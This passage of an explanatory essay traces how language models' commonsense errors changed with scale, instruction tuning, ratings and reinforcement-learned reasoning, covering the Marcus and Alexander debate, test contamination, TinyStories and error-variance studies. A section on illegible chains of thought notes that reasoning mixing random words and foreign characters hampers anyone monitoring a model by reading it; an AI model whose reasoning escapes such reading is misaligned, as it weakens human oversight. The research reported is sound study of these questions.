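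In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nost took a position between the two camps. A base model predicts what some writer would have written, including that writer's mistakes, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it can't give a right one. A larger model may also score better only because it is better at inferring the task from the prompt. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well with examples in its prompt as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after training on the task. From this nost concluded that scale mostly makes existing abilities more dependable and adds few new ones, though nost no longer fully endorsed every claim in the draft by the time it came out.

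Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex essay on GPT-2, made the optimists' case in June 2022 in *My Bet*. He described a cycle in which critics show that a new model fails at something trivial, a bigger model succeeds at it, and the critics find a slightly harder task. He predicted that any particular published failure would probably be gone within a year or two, but he did not claim to have refuted Marcus's argument about understanding.

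### Running the old prompts again

Alexander tested his prediction on a 2022 version of GPT-3. It correctly completed between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks them. One prompt described a bottle losing all its water. GPT-2 had continued it with "roughly 6-8 drops of beer". The newer model left a third of a litre of water in the bottle, which is less bizarre but still contradicts the word *all*.

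One of the doubtful cases was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which both models completed with "Spanish". Alexander defended the answer because Americans seldom tell one another in English that they speak English. This is reporting bias again, and a good prediction of what people write can look like a mistake about which language most people in Trenton speak. When he rephrased the prompt as a statement about somebody's first language, the model wrote "English".

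He also reran six of the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version four and a half points. In the dining table prompt, the newer version took the legs off the table. Another prompt described a glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette. The 2020 model had continued it with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, while the newer one wrote that the ash made the lemonade more bitter.

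Davis and Marcus (2022) answered Alexander in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning their whole collection of examples, only a few of which the magazine had printed. Successes rose from 45% to 50%, and clear failures fell from 45% to 40%. They objected that Alexander had tested only old failures, so his test could not detect deterioration. For example, the 2020 version had correctly given seven as the number of frogs on a log after two of six left and three joined, but the 2022 version gave five.

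Testing only failures also exaggerates improvement, because some failures are due to chance. If a model's answers vary randomly and it gets each prompt right half the time, rerunning six of its failures on the same model will produce three right answers on average. Alexander's four and a half out of six is not far above that. The rise from 45% to 50% could also easily be luck, since the samples contained only 157 and 80 tests.

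The rate of outright nonsense probably fell a good deal, though the pass rate hardly moved. Davis and Marcus marked strictly, so an answer failed whether it suggested eating cold tomato soup with a fork or strayed onto the subject of cremation. They reported that the 2022 model's errors were subtler and that it was much less likely to give "risibly bizarre answers" or go off on a tangent. Some nonsense remained, such as an answer in which a drink with suntan lotion in it "still smells and tastes the same" to a person who, according to the prompt, can't smell anything.

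In March 2023 a user gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and reported in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* that the model answered every one correctly.

| Prompts | Model | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection, 2020 | GPT-3 | 71 of 157 tests |
| Full collection, 2022 | GPT-3, newer version | 40 of 80 tests |
| GPT-2's failures, 2022 | GPT-3, newer version | 5 to 7 of 9 |
| GPT-3's failures, 2022 | GPT-3, newer version | 4.5 of 6 |
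| Both sets of failures, 2023 | GPT-4 | 15 of 15 |

### Whether the models had seen the answers

By 2023 these prompts were all over the web. In CACM's *How Not to Test GPT-3*, Marcus and Davis warned that whatever critics publish often ends up in training data, so a later success on the same words is weak evidence of a more general ability. They cited a study that had concluded that GPT-3 understood other people's beliefs. The study's test came from two psychology papers with more than 11,000 citations between them, and GPT-3 failed after small changes to the wording.

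Programming tests gave the suspicion some support. HiTZ's *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* describes how Horace He tried GPT-4 on the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of the ten recent ones. Outsiders can rarely check such cases. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) surveyed 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had published enough for others to judge how far tests and training data overlapped.

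Memorization is a less obvious explanation for the 15 prompts than for programming problems. One reader of the GPT-4 post pointed out that the published articles paired each prompt with GPT-3's bad answer, so a model that copied them would have repeated the mistakes. Another rephrased a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Alexander had also tried a similar example alongside each of GPT-2's old failures, to check that OpenAI had not put in the answers by hand.

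In 2022 the economist Gary Smith concluded that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers overnight. In January he had asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got contradictory answers, including "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March it gave the same sensible answer twice. Smith also asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. GPT-3 replied that it depended on the situation, but the next day it chose the match. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes these tests and reports that OpenAI denied the charge and Smith withdrew it. A reader who asked the campfire question several times in a row got several different answers, including one that recommended either tool, so the overnight change Smith saw may have been ordinary sampling.

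In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that models had become more likely to get any given example right. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. They therefore agreed that old failures would mostly disappear and that new ones would be easy to find.

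A critic who can keep trying new prompts will find a failure in any imperfect model, and an optimist who reruns old failures will nearly always find progress. Neither result shows how often a model writes nonsense. Running two models on a large set of private prompts, chosen before anyone has seen either model's answers, would avoid these problems.

### Small models in a small world

Larger models have made fewer of these errors than smaller ones in some studies but not in others. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a review of more than 250 studies, mainly of base models, found that text quality improved greatly with size but that models with hundreds of billions of parameters still made commonsense errors. Readers in the SCARECROW study marked fewer such errors in GPT-3's text than in GPT-2 Small's, but the larger Pythia models were no better than the smaller ones at avoiding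 impossible words that fit the topic.

A model's size may matter mainly in relation to how much the model has to learn. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, tested this by limiting what the training text covered. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, they required each one to use a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words. They also asked for random features, such as dialogue or a bad ending. They then trained transformers with between 1 million and about 80 million parameters on these stories.

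Eldan and Li wrote roughly 50 story openings, most of which stopped mid-sentence, and each model completed every opening ten times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 assessed each completion as if a pupil had written it, then gave it marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 8 layers | 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 |
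| TinyStories, 8 layers | 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 |
| TinyStories, 8 layers | 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 |
| TinyStories, 8 layers | 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 |
| GPT-2 Small | 125 million | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 8.75 | 9.93 |

A model with 2.5 million parameters beat one with 774 million on both measures. In one story, Jane makes a face at the soup her friend Tom has served. In the largest GPT-2's continuation, somebody shouts "I like my soup old and fresh!" In the continuation by the TinyStories model with 28 million parameters, Tom apologizes and offers her bread and cheese.

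The smaller TinyStories models still wrote nonsense, but the nonsense changed with model size. In another story opening, Lucy climbs a ladder onto a wall, the ladder falls, and a park ranger notices that she is stuck. A model with 2.5 million parameters wrote that Lucy and the ranger climbed up the ladder and arrived at the bottom. A model with 8.3 million parameters wrote that the ranger helped Lucy reach the top, although she was already there.

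Grammar also levelled off earlier in training than consistency, and a small model could master it while still writing inconsistent stories. Knowledge of facts depended more on the width of the network, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token, while keeping track of the story depended more on the number of layers. When a girl called Jane asks Alice and Jack for their names, a model with 21 million parameters but only one layer had Jack answer, "I'm Jane," while a model with four layers had Alice introduce them both correctly. This fits the account of attention given earlier, because a network with more layers can do more with what it has retrieved before it chooses a word.

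The comparison with GPT-2 favored the small models by design, because it tested them on children's stories, the only kind of text they had been trained on. GPT-2 had been trained on web pages of every kind, and the small models could not have written a news report. GPT-4, which judged the output, had also helped write the training stories, so it may have favored text that resembled its own. Neither point undermines the main result that a very small network can write several consistent paragraphs if the range of its text is narrow enough. This result is consistent with the statistical limit that Kalai and colleagues proved, since stories for toddlers contain few arbitrary facts to get wrong.

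If that is right, the breadth of the web contributed to GPT-2's nonsense as much as the difficulty of English did, and later models had more capacity to cover the same breadth. Later papers have built on the idea. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) cites work in which small models trained on simplified vocabulary outperformed larger ones. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) describes a successor to TinyStories and recommends it over the original because the new collection's grammar is more varied and so harder to learn.

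### Instructions and ratings

In the full title of his post, Alexander credits size with solving the flubs, but the model he tested also differed from the original GPT-3 in its training. Alexander, Davis and Marcus all used text-davinci-002, which Chang and Bergen list as instruction-tuned. In instruction tuning, a base model is still trained to predict the next token, but on text that consists of instructions followed by good responses. It then continues a prompt as if it were text of this kind, so after an odd question it gives more probability to a helpful answer and less to a strange story.

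In the rerun by Davis and Marcus, scores rose by five points under strict marking, and there were far fewer bizarre tangents. This is only a rough measure of the effect, because OpenAI may have changed other things between 2020 and 2022.

Training on human ratings changes the objective itself. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and people rank them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r that predicts the ranking:

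P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it writes responses with higher scores.

A rating applies to the whole response, unlike the loss in next-token training. A rater who notices a fire on the seabed can therefore give the story a low rating, and the model can learn to avoid such stories. But it can learn this only from faults that raters notice, and readers easily overlook impossible details that fit the topic.

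OpenAI applied both kinds of training to a model called InstructGPT. AIwire's *Latest OpenAI GPT-3 Research Finds That Larger Models Not Always Best* (2022) reports that a version with 1.3 billion parameters followed users' intentions better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so post-training helped more for that purpose than a hundredfold increase in size. But a model that follows instructions well can still describe something impossible. *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (2022) cites an example in which ChatGPT, which also had this training, wrote that when you fry an egg, the eggshell holds the white and the yolk together. Huang and colleagues found that post-training can also make a model overconfident.

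### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out intermediate steps can use them as context for its answer. In May 2022 many people were excited that GPT-3 did better on some benchmarks if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Marcus reports that Davis got the method to fail on his first try. Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that somebody must first bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months. Each step is fluent and the conclusion follows from them in form, but the nine months apply to a new cow, not the one that died.

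Later models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its V3 base model with a method called group relative policy optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and each receives a reward r, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then calculates how much better each solution did than the group:

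advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 out of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions and lowers it in the wrong ones. A solution in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it still receives the full reward, so the model can learn to correct itself. Imitating finished texts teaches this less well.

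*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It reached 86.7% with majority voting, in which the model attempts each problem many times and only its most common answer is graded.

Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answer. Programs are less reliable at checking whether a story makes sense, so the gain may not carry over to stories. In ConStory-Bench, GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest rate of detected contradictions, but it differed from the other models in many ways besides reasoning.

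### Reasoning that readers can't follow

Rewarding a model for correct answers does little to keep its working readable. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, which the company attributed to a base model trained mostly on English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then rewarded the model for keeping to one language as well as for correct answers, and trained it further on ordinary writing. The language reward reduced accuracy somewhat, but R1 still scored 79.8% on the same competition.

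The problem has not gone away entirely. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examines 14 models and reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The reasoning of Claude models was more legible. If the finding holds, some models trained to give correct answers are again producing something close to pure nonsense, in reasoning that users may never read. This matters to anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

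It is uncertain how common such illegible reasoning is. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another researcher ran the same code on R1 through a different hosting company. The average illegibility score, where higher is worse, was 2.30 instead of 4.30. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. How a company runs a model may therefore account for much of R1's illegibility, as it did for the gibberish that ChatGPT and Claude produced in 2024 and 2025. It is less likely to explain R1-Zero's illegibility, which DeepSeek observed itself.

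### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Majority voting helps only if a model's wrong answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much they do. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Here "incoherence" means inconsistent outcomes over repeated attempts, not nonsensical sentences. A model that described a fire on the seabed in every attempt would have an error-incoherence of zero, while one that gave a different sensible but wrong date each time would score high.

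Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model answers the question ten times. The table uses squared error, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. All three gave similar results.

| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A five times, B five times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
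| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The best of these models has the highest error-incoherence because its few remaining errors are all lapses. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples for each question. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their error.

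Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half was substantially more inconsistent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced inconsistency in every model except Sonnet 4. So attempts seem to run long partly because the model is struggling.

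Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size using Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped general knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose because bias fell faster than variance, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Larger models often knew enough to get a hard question right on average but not reliably, which is close to what nost had expected of scale.

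Ensembling, which averages several attempts, attacks the variance directly. With E attempts the error becomes

error = bias² + variance / E

For the model in the last row of the table, averaging nine attempts would cut the error from 0.20 to 0.04. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern by taking 320 samples per science question from o4-mini and averaging up to 32 of them at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples averaged, and bias did not change. Averaging therefore can't remove an error that the model makes every time, and a test based on repeated sampling can't detect it. The researchers add that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo a step and try again. Stories pose a different problem, since their plots can't be averaged.

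### Late 2026

Kalai and colleagues remarked in 2025, without giving figures, that the best models rarely produce nonsense, and the tests of 2026 mostly find errors over longer stretches. ExeWorldBench is the closest thing to a current test of physical common sense, and even GPT-6 Astra scored lower on it as the sequences of events got longer. Wan and Chen's judge still reported contradictions in stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, though some were doubtless false alarms.

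These results suggest that a current model is much less likely than GPT-2 to describe a fire burning under water in the sentence after a ship sinks, but that it may still make this error several chapters later.
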